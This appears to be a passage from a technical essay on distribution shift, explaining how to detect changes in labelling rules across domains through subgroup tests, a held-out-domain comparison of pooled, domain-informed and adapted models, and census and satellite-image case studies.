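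A change that affects few people can also be hard to see in an average. If a new labelling rule adds 40 points of error for 5% of patients, the overall error rises by only 2 points. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests for subgroups with a large loss in performance, and has separate tests for changes in the inputs and changes in the outcomes. One of its cases is a model that predicts whether heart-failure patients will return to hospital within 30 days, at an academic hospital and a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. The two hospitals serve quite different populations, so someone comparing only overall accuracy could easily mistake a change in patients for a change in outcomes.

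All such tests depend on what counts as X, as the missing education data showed, and this is also true when X is the features that a neural network learns. Cai and colleagues examined satellite images of land use, with images from before 2013 as the source and images from 2016 onwards as the target. They compared pooled training with a domain-adversarial network, which aligns the features of the two domains. The adversarial network lost less accuracy from changes in the distribution of its features but much more from changes in the relation between features and labels, and its target accuracy was no better. Zhao and colleagues had predicted this trade-off in theory.

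### A check with held-out domains

Anyone with labelled data from several domains can test directly whether the rule changes and whether domain metadata help to predict the change:

1. Hold out one whole domain, together with any data in the other domains that come from the same people or devices. Split it into one part that supplies the metadata or labels and another for testing.
2. Train a pooled model and a domain-informed model on the remaining domains. Give both the same architecture, with a constant in place of the metadata for the pooled model, and tune both by holding out further whole domains.
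3. Adapt a copy of the pooled model to labels from the first part of the held-out domain.
4. Compare all three models on the test part, then repeat with each domain held out in turn.

If the adapted model is clearly better than the pooled one, the held-out domain probably has a different rule, provided the pooled model had enough capacity and data to learn a common one. If the domain-informed model is also better than the pooled one, the metadata help to predict the rule. Substituting another domain's metadata, the placebo used in the kernel experiments, tests whether the improvement comes only from the extra inputs.

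The uncertainty depends mainly on the number of domains. Suppose the domain-informed model is better by 1 point on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of 3 points across domains. With 51 domains, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so the improvement is probably real. With 10 domains, it is about 0.9 points, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. These standard errors are slightly too small, because the training sets overlap.

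Zeng and colleagues tried a version of the adaptation step. They used a language model to turn each census record into a vector, trained a small neural network on one state, and adapted it with 32 labelled examples from another. On the health insurance task, adaptation raised performance by 1.2 points on average over all 2,550 pairs of states, and by 5.4 points over the 500 worst pairs. The gain was larger where P(Y|X) had changed more, as expected if the labels were correcting the rule.

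They also added a vector describing each state's economy, based on its Wikipedia page. Together with adaptation, this improved the F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, by a further 1.4 points on average. But each network had trained on a single state, so the vector was the same for every training example. The network therefore could not learn how labelling rules vary with the economy, and the gain must come from something else. Training on 50 of the 51 domains, each with its own vector, would be a real test of domain-informed training.

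Measuring posterior drift does not show that P(X) can predict it. For example, unlabelled records from states A and B might not show which state has more graduates. Puerto Rico's unlabelled records do differ from California's, for example in people's occupations. But the 50 states include no mostly Spanish-speaking domain from which a predictor trained on them could learn how such differences relate to income.
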